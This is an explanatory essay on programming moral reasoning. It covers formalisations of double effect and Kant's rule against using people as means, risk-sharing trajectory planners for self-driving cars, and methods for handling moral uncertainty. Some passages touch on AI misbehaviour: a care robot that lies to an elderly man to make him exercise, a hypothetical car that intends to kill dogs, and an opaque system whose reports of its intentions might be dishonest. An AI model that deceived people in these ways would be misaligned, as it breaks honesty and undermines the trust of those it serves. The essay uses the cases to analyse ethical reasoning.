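An accurate description of an action and its results can leave out something that matters morally. Suppose two pilots each kill ten civilians in a war. The first bombs a weapons factory, knowing people who live nearby will die. The second bombs civilians, hoping their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. Many people think the second pilot acts wrongly even if the first does not, but a program that records only the death toll can't distinguish the two cases.

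The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need.

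*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) splits the doctrine of double effect into five conditions that a program can check one at a time. An action is permissible only if it meets all five.

| Condition | Input it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The act itself is good or neutral. | A rating for the act, apart from its effects |
| 2. The agent intends no bad effect. | A list of what the agent intends, and a rating for each effect |
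| 3. The agent intends some good effect. | The same list and ratings |
| 4. No bad effect is a means to a good one. | The causal links between effects |
| 5. The good effects outweigh the bad ones. | Amounts of good and harm |

The program can check all but the fourth of these by looking up entries and adding numbers. To check the fourth, it has to work out what would have happened if one of the effects had not occurred.

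### Changing one fact and recomputing the rest

A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In the simplest kind, every variable is true or false. In an intervention, the program sets one variable to a chosen value, ignoring that variable's own equation, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The program can then apply a "but-for" test, in which one fact caused another if both are true and the second would have been false if the first had been false.

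The standard examples involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The equations are:

- one dies = pull
- five die = not pull

If the bystander pulls the switch, "one dies" is true and "five die" is false. To test whether the death is a means, the program sets "one dies" to false and keeps "pull" true, as if the person had jumped clear. The second equation depends only on the switch, so "five die" remains false. The five survive whether or not the one dies, so the death is a side effect.

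In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley:

- one dies = push
- five die = not (one dies)

Pushing him makes "one dies" true and "five die" false, as before. But when the program holds "one dies" at false, "five die" becomes true. The plan works only if he dies, so his death is a means and the fourth condition forbids the push.

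Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, added a case in which the side track loops back to the main one. If the trolley didn't hit the person on the side track, it would continue round the loop and kill the five from the other direction. The five now die if nobody pulls the switch or if the one survives:

- one dies = pull
- five die = (not pull) or (not (one dies))

| Value | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
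|---|---|---|---|
| Action | true | true | true |
| One dies | true | true | true |
| Five die | false | false | false |
| One dies, after the intervention | false | false | false |
| Five die, after the intervention | false | true | true |
| Is the death a means? | no | yes | yes |

The program therefore permits pulling the ordinary switch and forbids pulling the one in the loop. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because the bystander does the same thing to the same person in both cases, and the only difference is some track behind that person. The program ran its test correctly, so anyone who rejects the answer has to reject the fourth condition or the program's test for it. A few philosophers would instead deny that pulling the ordinary switch is permissible, as Thomson herself did in 2008.

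### One model, several principles

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that evaluates one causal model under several moral principles. Its designers want a robot to detect when the principles conflict, so that it can hesitate or ask a person. They also built a prototype robot, IMMANUEL, that can state which condition an action violates.

The model of the switch case counts each death as −1 and each survival as +1. Pulling the switch scores 5 − 1 = 4, and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian principle requires pulling it. The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. It permits both options here, because under each one someone dies who would survive under the other. Double effect permits pulling the switch because the act itself is neutral, the bystander intends only to save the five, the one death is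 not a means to saving them, and the total is above zero.

The designers tested two more cases. In one, a boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest person overboard. In the other, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The claim is false, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthier.

| Principle | Pull the switch / refrain | Throw the man overboard / refrain | Lie / refrain |
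|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permits / forbids | permits / forbids | permits / forbids |
| Pareto | permits / permits | permits / forbids | permits / permits |
| Double effect | permits / not applicable | permits / not applicable | forbids / not applicable |

The lie fails the fourth condition. Without the false belief, Mr Smith would not be motivated, would not exercise and would not become healthier, so the program classifies the belief as a bad means to a good end.

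In the boat case, the heaviest man would drown anyway if the boat sank, so the but-for test surprisingly implies that throwing him overboard did not cause his death. His death is therefore not counted among the action's effects. The test also implies that someone who shoots a man already dying of poison has not caused his death. More elaborate definitions of cause, such as those of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, deal with some of these cases, but HERA uses the but-for test.

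HERA's five conditions also don't compare an action with its alternatives. If the bystander could send the trolley down an empty siding, pulling the switch towards the one person would still score 4 and pass. The New Catholic Encyclopedia's version of the doctrine rules this out because it requires the agent to achieve the good effect without the bad one where possible. An auditor who also ran the utilitarian principle would notice the problem, since the empty siding scores 6.

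The paper is also unclear about what the program should return when someone does nothing. Its table marks the principle of double effect as not applicable to refraining, while part of the text says the principle permits it. The five formulas as written would forbid it, because a person who refrains brings about no intended good and so fails the third condition. A programmer could reasonably implement any of these three results.

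### Using people merely as means

Double effect concerns whether a harm is used as a means, whereas Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means and not also as an end concerns how people are used. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) added this rule, which is separate from Kant's universal law test, to HERA in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Their models list the people involved, the goals of each action, and whether each action or result affects each person positively or negatively.

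- A person counts as an end if some goal of the action affects them positively and no goal affects them negatively.
- On the first reading, a person counts as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects them and also causes one of the goals.
- On the second reading, a person counts as a means if the action or any of its direct consequences affects them.

Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits an action if everyone who counts as a means also counts as an end. They offer two readings of "means" and leave the choice to the modeller. If people count as means only when they play a part in achieving the goal, a bystander may switch the trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it kills one, because that person plays no part in saving the five. If everyone the action affects counts as a means, the bystander may not pull the switch, because the trolley kills the person on the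 side track and no goal benefits them.

The rule can forbid actions that harm nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers to make her happy, because seeing her happy will make Celia happy. Alice's happiness is a means to Bob's goal but not part of it, so the program forbids the gift. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the program permits it. The rule can also be more lenient than double effect. It lets a man have his leg amputated to save his life because his survival benefits him, even though the amputation is a harm used as a means.

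Olson objects that the model rests on an informal and subjective notion of what "affects" someone. One of Lindner and Bentzen's own examples supports the objection. A man in severe pain plans suicide, and the program forbids it because his goal, being dead, does not affect him positively. The code records this judgement as an empty list beside the word "dead", although philosophers have argued for centuries over whether death can be good or bad for the person who dies. If the modeller had entered the end of his pain as a benefit to him, the same rule would have permitted the suicide.

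The rule also permits Bob to walk past Alice while she drowns, since ignoring her doesn't use her. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, which requires the agent to choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent another of Kant's examples, the duty not to waste one's talents.

### Deriving an intention

In HERA, the modeller enters what the agent intends. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes a program that derives the agent's intentions instead. It uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, which extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do.

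These operators need special rules. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If a program treated "knows" as an ordinary relation, it could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly prove that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The calculus blocks this substitution.

In the trolley simulations, two people are on the main track. The program receives three premises: the agent knows what situation it is in, it ought to save the two people in that situation, and it believes that it ought to. The program then derives that the agent intends to save them. An auditor can therefore see where the intention came from, which a hand-typed list of intentions wouldn't show.

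Their test for a means also differs from HERA's, which makes one fact false. Their program removes every statement about the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the large man, nothing stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means. The program permitted the switch and forbade the push, and each check took about a second or less. The printed formula contains an error. It keeps the statements about the man and discards everything else, which is the opposite of what the accompanying explanation describes, so code copied from the formula would run the wrong test.

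Even the intended test can classify harm as a means when it isn't one. Suppose a nurse catches an infection while caring for patients who then recover. If the program removes every statement about the nurse, nobody cares for the patients and they don't recover, so her infection counts as a means to their recovery. HERA's test gives the right answer, because the patients would still recover if she had stayed healthy.

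Both tests forbid pulling the switch in the loop case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that most philosophers and the participants in experiments consider pulling it permissible. They mention the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect as a solution, which they describe as allowing an agent to use a harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. But in their simulations, the push off the footbridge failed only the condition about means. If a programmer removed that condition to permit pulling the switch in the loop case, the program would permit the push too, unless someone also specified that the agent intends the man to be hit.

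Their version of the doctrine also requires that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They left this condition out of the program because it involves difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, reported that researchers had used the calculus for several versions of double effect and for virtue ethics, but they only sketched an algorithm for automating some of the proofs.

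Representing intentions lets a program distinguish agents that behave identically. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Someone who saw only the cars' movements could not tell them apart, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require any system under test to reveal at least its intentions and prohibitions. They point out that asking an opaque system what it intends means trusting it to report honestly.

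### Judging a whole plan

A robot usually carries out a series of actions, and judging each one separately can give the wrong answer. For example, a utilitarian robot might have to do slight harm first to make a large benefit possible later. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) therefore defined six principles for judging whole plans and proved how hard it is to check a plan under each.

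| Principle | Pull the switch | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological: no action is bad in itself | permits | forbids | polynomial time |
| Do no harm: the plan causes no harm | forbids | forbids | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm: no harm is a means | permits | forbids | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permits | forbids | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | permits | permits | PSPACE-complete |
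| Asimovian: no harm that any plan could avoid | forbids | forbids | PSPACE-complete |

The last column shows how the work grows with the size of the problem. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as its square. For the deontological principle, the program just reads through the plan and looks up each action's rating.

Checking whether a plan satisfies the doctrine of double effect is co-NP-complete. If a plan fails, there is always short evidence of the failure that can be checked quickly, but every known method of finding that evidence can take exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty arises because several actions can contribute to the same result. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing the light from either action alone makes no difference, so the program detects that light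 was necessary only when it removes both. Removing every occurrence of an effect at once doesn't always work either. If a plan presses a lamp's switch twice, cancelling both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while cancelling one changes it. The program may therefore have to try every combination of occurrences, and 30 occurrences have over a billion combinations.

PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. A computer can solve them with a manageable amount of memory, but may need an enormous amount of time. Checking a plan against the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete because the program must compare the plan's final result with every result that any other plan could reach. Jeremy, the program for adding up pleasure, did not have this problem because its user listed the actions.

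These results also matter to auditors. If a program rejects a plan because it uses harm as a means, it can print the combination of effects it removed, and an auditor can rerun the plan without them and see the goal fail. If the program approves the plan, there may be no comparably short proof that the goal would still be reached whichever combination was removed. Under a utilitarian rule, even a rejection may be impractical to check, because the better plan could be extremely long. These results describe the worst case, though, and a computer can check a short plan, such as pulling a switch, almost instantly.

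### Who draws the variables?

The footbridge equations above contain a questionable assumption. They make the survival of the five depend on the man's death, but his body would stop the trolley even if he somehow survived the collision. A more careful modeller might write:

- on the track = push
- one dies = on the track
- five die = not (on the track)

If the program now holds "one dies" at false, "on the track" is still true and "five die" is still false. The death now counts as a side effect, although the events are the same. Lindner and colleagues avoid this in their model of the footbridge by using a single value, "deadOnTrack", for the man's death and his position. If they had separated the two, pushing him would have failed only the first condition, because they rated pushing as bad in itself.

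The example of the robot's lie to Mr Smith has the same weakness. He exercises because he believes the robot, and whether the belief is false doesn't affect his health. A modeller who used separate variables for the belief and its falsity could make the falsity a side effect, and the program would then permit the lie.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it was a difficulty for the doctrine long before anyone programmed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged. The American philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose, rather than whether the harm itself is useful. HERA's first reading of Kant's rule is close to this test. In the more careful model, it would still count the man on the footbridge as a means, provided the modeller recorded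 that being on the track affects him.

The list of intentions is open to a similar objection. Research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests that people are more likely to describe a result as intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who diverts a trolley towards a worker may seem to intend the worker's death if the aim is to save a rare flower, but only to foresee it if the aim is to save five people. A modeller who already thinks an action is wrong might therefore enter the harm as intended, and the program would return the modeller's own opinion as its verdict.

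A critic can at least see these choices and test them. Someone who doubts the footbridge verdict can separate the death from the position in the equations, run the program again and show that the verdict depends on that one decision. The test doesn't show which equations are right, and an organisation that let each modeller decide would get inconsistent verdicts. It could adopt a convention, such as always testing the event that harms the victim (here the collision) rather than the death that follows. That convention would permit pulling the ordinary switch and forbid the push however the modeller represented the death, but it would still forbid pulling the switch in the loop.

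## What should the program return when the facts or the moral theory are in doubt?

In the trolley examples, the bystander knows exactly who will die and the programmer knows which moral rule to apply. People usually have to decide with less knowledge. A doctor may think a drug has a 70% chance of helping a patient, and may also doubt whether helping her matters more than respecting her refusal to take it. The designer's choice of output determines how much of this doubt the user can see.

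### Verdicts, rankings, scores, reasons and refusals

Suppose Ruth, who has mild dementia, refuses a drug that would probably relieve her pain. The staff can respect her refusal, give her the drug anyway or offer a milder drug she would accept. A program could return any of five things.

| Output | Example | What the user learns | What the user can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Offer the milder drug | which option won | the conclusion as a whole |
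| Ranking | Milder drug, then no drug, then the first drug | which option came second | the order of any two options |
| Score | 0.62, 0.58 and 0.31 | how close the options were | the size of a gap |
| Reasons | Ruth probably has capacity, and the milder drug relieves most of the pain | which considerations counted | a particular fact or priority |
| Refusal to decide | No recommendation, because nobody has assessed Ruth's capacity | what is missing | whether the missing item matters |

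A verdict is the easiest output to act on, but it gives a critic little to examine. Reasons give a critic the most, because someone can check whether Ruth has capacity, but this helps only if the reasons come from a faithful trace of the program's steps. A program can return a verdict together with the scores and reasons behind it.

Many programs turn a score into a verdict with a cut-off. METHAD's is 0.5, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite advice. The designer could instead have the program refer the case, without a verdict, when the score is between 0.4 and 0.6. A small change in the score could still turn a verdict into a referral, but an input error would have to move the score by about 0.2 to reverse the advice. The band therefore needs to be wider than the program's usual error, which the designer can estimate only by testing the program.

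### Risk as probability times harm

When the facts are in doubt, programmers commonly define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. On a scale where 1 is the greatest harm, a 10% chance of a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.05, and so is a 5% chance of a harm of 1. Treating the two as equal is a moral assumption, because some people would accept a likely bruise to avoid a small chance of death even if the calculated risks were the same.

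A larger moral question arises when an action puts several people at risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that has to choose such actions many times during a drive. It generates a set of possible trajectories (paths with speeds) and estimates how much risk each one imposes on each road user. It then selects a trajectory, which the vehicle follows for one time step before the program plans again.

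The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harms come from a formula based on mass, speed, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle it hits. First the planner works out how much the collision would change each party's speed:

change in A's speed = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car going at 15 metres per second hits a cyclist going at 5 metres per second in the same direction, their relative speed is 10 metres per second. If the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The designers fitted an S-shaped function to American crash records. It converts the change in speed into a harm value between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a serious injury or worse.

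The designers left out age and gender, and they chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But any harm score has to either rank the two or treat them as equal. If harm is the probability of a serious injury or worse, a crash certain to kill someone gets the same score as one certain to injure them seriously.

### Two ways past a cyclist

In an invented example, a car is coming up behind a cyclist and it is too late to brake. The car can stay in its lane and pass close to the cyclist, or pass wide and risk hitting an oncoming car. To keep the arithmetic simple, the probabilities are much higher than in ordinary driving.

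| | Pass closely | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Total risk | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A program that minimises total risk passes the cyclist closely, while one that minimises the highest individual risk passes wide, because that lowers the cyclist's risk even though it raises the total. Better sensors wouldn't remove this difference, since both programs use the same probabilities and harms.

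The planner combines several principles instead of choosing one:

- The Bayes term is the average risk to everyone involved.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between two people.
- The maximin term is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- The responsibility term adds up each person's risk multiplied by a figure for how far that person is responsible for it, from 0 to just under 1.

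The risk cost of a trajectory is

risk cost = w_B × Bayes + w_E × equality + w_M × maximin − w_B × responsibility

where each w is a weight. The planner normally adds costs for comfort and for slow progress, then picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

In the example, the Bayes terms are 0.02 for passing closely and 0.03 for passing wide, and the equality terms are 0.04 and 0.02. Suppose every weight is 1, γ is 1, nobody is responsible for the danger, and the two trajectories are equally comfortable and quick. The total is then 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.56 for passing closely and 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.85 for passing wide, so the car chooses the lower total and passes closely. The maximin terms, 0.5 and 0.8, make up almost all of both totals because they leave out the probability.

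Raising γ shrinks that term. When γ is 20, passing closely still wins, 0.060 to 0.062, but when γ is 21, passing wide wins, 0.059 to 0.060. Members of the public might well have opinions about how to share risk between a cyclist and a passenger, but few would think to ask about the value of γ.

The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner sorts trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision if followed, above the maximum risk, and valid. It chooses from the best level available. If no trajectory is valid, it considers only the risk cost, ignoring comfort and progress. With a maximum of 0.05, passing closely is invalid and the car passes wide whatever γ is. With a maximum of 0.07, both trajectories are valid and the planner compares their costs. Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society to set the maximum and the weights.

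The responsibility formula appears to contain a mistake. The designers gave this term the same weight as the Bayes term so that the planner would never increase a responsible person's risk without some benefit. But the printed formula divides the Bayes sum, and not the responsibility sum, by the number of people. Suppose three people are involved and the cyclist has broken a traffic rule, which gives them a responsibility of 0.5. The cyclist's risk of 0.06 adds 0.02 to the Bayes term, and the responsibility term subtracts 0.03. On these two terms alone, a plan would score better if it put the cyclist in more danger. The equality term might outweigh this effect. The code may also include the missing division, which an auditor could check because the code is public.

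### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some from recorded traffic and some designed to be dangerous. Because most risks were close to zero, they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users.

The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in cars, because a collision would hurt them more.

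This result comes from the same risk estimates that the planner tries to minimise, so the simulated accidents are a better test. They mostly fit the pattern, but the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. The designers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They also used a single set of equal weights, so the results don't show which principle caused the difference. They couldn't test the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car.

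*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to its own car and minimising the risk to other road users. An auditor could run the same scene from each perspective to see whose safety the chosen trajectory favours.

### When the moral theory is in doubt

The planner's weights represent a compromise that somebody has already made. A program can instead take the user's uncertainty about moral theories as an input. The user gives each theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and each theory gives each option a score for choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The program then calculates

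expected choiceworthiness = sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × the option's choiceworthiness under that theory)

and picks the option with the highest result. *Moral Uncertainty Tool* (2021) describes a short Python program that lets users enter theories and credences in this way.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the method with the case of Susan, who has three options. She knows the first is slightly wrong. Each of the other two has a 50% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being deeply wrong. If a slight wrong scores −1, a deep wrong −100 and a right action 0, the first option has an expected score of −1 and the others −50 each. The program therefore recommends the only option that is certain to be wrong. This is sensible, but a user who saw only the verdict and then learned that it was wrong under every theory would probably assume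 the program was broken.

Suppose the staff are deciding whether to respect Ruth's refusal (X) or give her the drug anyway (Y). They have a credence of 0.6 in theory A, which puts autonomy first, and 0.4 in theory B, which puts welfare first.

| Option | Theory A | Theory B | Expected score | Expected score with B's scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: respect the refusal | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 6 |
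| Y: give the drug | 0 | 20 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Suppose the program adds the scores from theories A and B, and option Y beats option X by 8 to 6. If the programmer halves every score under theory B, X wins by 6 to 4. Halving the scores changes nothing within theory B, much as converting a distance from one unit to another doesn't change the distance. Y still ranks first under B, and a benefit that was twice as large as another still is. But adding the scores of A and B requires a common unit, and neither theory supplies one. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and some of them think it has no solution.

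A theory that assigns enormous values can also determine the result of the calculation, even if someone has very little credence in it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. Someone with a credence of only 0.0001% in this theory would still weigh a lie as heavily as 10^94 lives, so by this calculation they should not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

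### Following the most likely theory

The staff could avoid comparing theories by acting on the one they find most likely, a rule known as My Favorite Theory. With a credence of 0.6 in theory A, they would respect Ruth's refusal whatever scale theory B uses.

This rule's verdict depends on how the user divides up the theories. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 60% in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under the rule she should kill. Then she learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different theories and gives each of them 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so under the rule she should not kill, although both versions of utilitarianism permit it and her total credence in them is still 60%. In a program, splitting one row of the input table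 into two would reverse the verdict.

The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as the same only if the user is certain they will never face a situation where the two give different answers. This makes the rule precise, but it splits most people's beliefs into a huge number of theories with a tiny credence in each. Someone could be almost certain that the right theory is one of a family that all recommend sharing equally, and still have to follow a rival theory because they find it more likely than any single member of the family.

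### Putting theories on one scale

Normalisation puts theories' scores on a common scale before the program adds them. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options' scores the same for every theory. Variance normalisation instead makes the spread of the scores the same, by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean).

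The two methods can give different results. Suppose there are four care plans. Under Theory A, which has a credence of 0.4, a plan scores 10 or 0 depending only on whether it breaks a certain rule. Under Theory B, which has a credence of 0.6, plans receive graded scores.

| Plan | Theory A | Theory B | Expected score, range | Expected score, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
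| 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 0.60 | 1.68 |

The ranges are 10 and 14, while both standard deviations are 5, so range normalisation picks plan 2 and variance normalisation picks plan 4. Range normalisation favours a theory like A because every plan is at the top or bottom of A's scale. *Statistical normalization methods* argues against range normalisation with an extreme case. Someone is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying to a murderer to save one's family is as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so the method rules out the lie even though the person is only 1% confident in the ban.

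Variance normalisation is better in this respect, and its defenders argue that it gives theories with equal credence equal influence. But the verdict can depend on options that nobody would choose. Plan 3 is no better than plan 4 under either theory, yet if the programmer removes plan 3 and recalculates the standard deviations, plan 2 beats plan 4 by 1.48 to 1.46. An auditor would therefore need the complete list of options, including the inferior ones.

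When there are only two options, as with X and Y, normalising makes the gap between them the same size for every theory. The option favoured by theories with more total credence then wins, so X beats Y even if the stakes are trivial under theory A and catastrophic under theory B.

The remedy for both problems is to normalise over all the options a person might ever face, instead of just those in the present case. A theory can then treat some cases as more serious than others. But nobody has a list of every possible option, and the method's defenders accept that it would be hard to use. They are trying to establish what makes a choice correct, while a programmer needs a procedure for making it. Gustafsson adds in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, like My Favorite Theory, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according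 to every theory the person believes in.

### Letting the theories vote

Voting avoids the need for a common scale. Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament in which moral theories have delegates, which he called a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea, giving each theory delegates in proportion to the user's credence in it.

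In Ruth's case, 60 delegates might represent theory A and 40 theory B. X beats Y by 60 votes to 40, and changing B's scale makes no difference. The milder drug (Z) scores 9 under A and 18 under B. If Z is added and each delegate votes only for a favourite, Z gets no votes and X still wins. If delegates can approve every option at least 80% as good as their favourite, all 100 approve Z and it wins. If the threshold is 95%, Z gets no approvals and X wins again. The designer has replaced the arbitrary scale with a choice of voting rule and another cut-off.

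Voting also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, approval voting picks an option that 50% of delegates consider merely acceptable over one that 45% consider by far the best. Ignoring the stakes also prevents the theory about lying from determining the result with its 10^100 lives.

### A moral parliament in working software

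Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built its Moral Parliament Tool to help donors divide money between charitable projects. The inputs are worldviews, projects and the number of delegates for each worldview.

A worldview consists of numbers, mostly from 0 to 1, for the importance of different beneficiaries, present and future people, preventing bad things as opposed to creating good ones, and values such as pleasure and justice. It also includes an attitude to risk. A project has a breakdown of who and what would benefit, and a scale, which is how much value it would create if it succeeded and the user fully valued everything it did. The tool combines these numbers into a score for each project under each worldview.

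Suppose a project has a scale of 100, with 90% of its benefits going to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. If we consider only who benefits, the project scores (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) × 100 = 92 under a worldview that gives humans an importance of 1 and these animals 0.2. It scores 90 if the animals are given no importance. A user who objects to the difference can see that it comes from the 0.2 and change that number.

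The user then chooses an allocation rule. The developers tried several rules on a parliament based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, a community that tries to use evidence to do the most good. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians. The options were nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

| Allocation rule | How it works | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|
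| My Favorite Theory | follows the worldview with the most delegates | preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | maximises the average score, weighted by credence | shrimp welfare and an AI project |
| Ranked choice voting | repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes | shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | picks the division of money that most delegates approve | a mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
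| Moral Marketplace | lets each worldview spend its own share | the widest mixture |
| Nash bargaining | starts from those shares and allows deals that benefit every party | nearly the same as Moral Marketplace |

The same moral beliefs and the same facts about the projects therefore led to very different spending. A donor who saw only one row might understandably but wrongly think that the survey's moral views alone determined the spending. The two rules that produced the widest mixture also work only for something divisible, and a hospital can't give 60% of Ruth's decision to one theory and 40% to the other.

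The tool's inputs are also open to dispute. The developers chose default scales partly so that the worldviews would rank the projects in an intuitive order, so a sensible-looking ranking is weak evidence that the model is right. They found it hard to agree on many other numbers, and they doubt that their format suits deontologists, who may care more about what is permissible than about amounts of value. For example, a Kantian who objects to a charity because it deceives its donors would have no obvious place to enter that objection. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising* adds that some users may not know how to put a number on their credences.

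### Testing the answer before giving it

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input, running the program again and seeing whether the output changes. The developers did this with the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project to warn the public about threats to human survival. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the project did badly under all three rules they reported. When they increased its scale tenfold, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. The change made no difference under a worldview that counts only people who are alive now, because all the extra value was in the future.

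The opposite test keeps the facts fixed and changes the moral views. Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements* applies the tool to imaginary public health projects of roughly equal scale, so that differences in the results come from the worldviews.

A program can run these tests itself and include the results in its output. Suppose X and Y are the only options for Ruth. The program could report that giving the drug wins, but that respecting her refusal would win if the credence in theory A rose from 0.6 to above 0.67, or if theory B's scores were less than three quarters of their present size. Few people could defend their credences or scales that precisely, so the staff should not rely on the verdict.

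The milder drug changes this. Its expected score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 18 = 12.6, and it stays first if the programmer multiplies B's scores by any number between about 0.09 and 6.7. It also stays first at any credence in A from 0.19 to 0.94. The staff can therefore see that they should offer Ruth the milder drug without solving the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

Changing one input at a time can make a verdict look more stable than it is. A credence of 0.3 in A and a tripling of B's scores are each within those limits, but together they give the first drug 42 and the milder one 40.5. A thorough test would also change inputs in combination.

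The output should also keep doubts about facts separate from doubts about values. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) proposes a single sum, in which each term multiplies the probability of a circumstance, the probability of giving priority to a principle in that circumstance, and the value of the action. If a trace showed only the product of the two probabilities, say 0.1, the user couldn't tell whether the circumstance was unlikely or the principle had a low priority. The formula also requires the probabilities of the circumstances to add to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one of them can occur. But two of the paper's examples, a patient being in critical condition and a patient having a history of heart disease, could easily both be true of the same patient.

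Sensitivity analysis is the better output when a person has time to read it and can act on it. If the verdict in Ruth's case depends on whether she has capacity, the staff can arrange an assessment and run the program again. If it depends on the scale of theory B, no measurement will help, and the decision should go to whoever is responsible for the hospital's policy.

Declining to decide is better when the verdict changes within the range of reasonable inputs, nobody can narrow that range in time, and a competent person can take over. The program should state which input caused it to decline, so that the user can dispute it. But declining has consequences too. While the staff wait for an ethics committee, Ruth goes without the drug, just as she would if the program had recommended respecting her refusal. A program that declined every hard case would also give advice only when people hardly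 needed it.

A car about to hit a cyclist has no time to refer the decision to a committee, so the trajectory planner has lower levels from which it can still choose when every trajectory is too risky. Its designers can do the sensitivity analysis beforehand by running the same dangerous scenes with different weights and risk limits, and can publish the cases where the car's choice changes.

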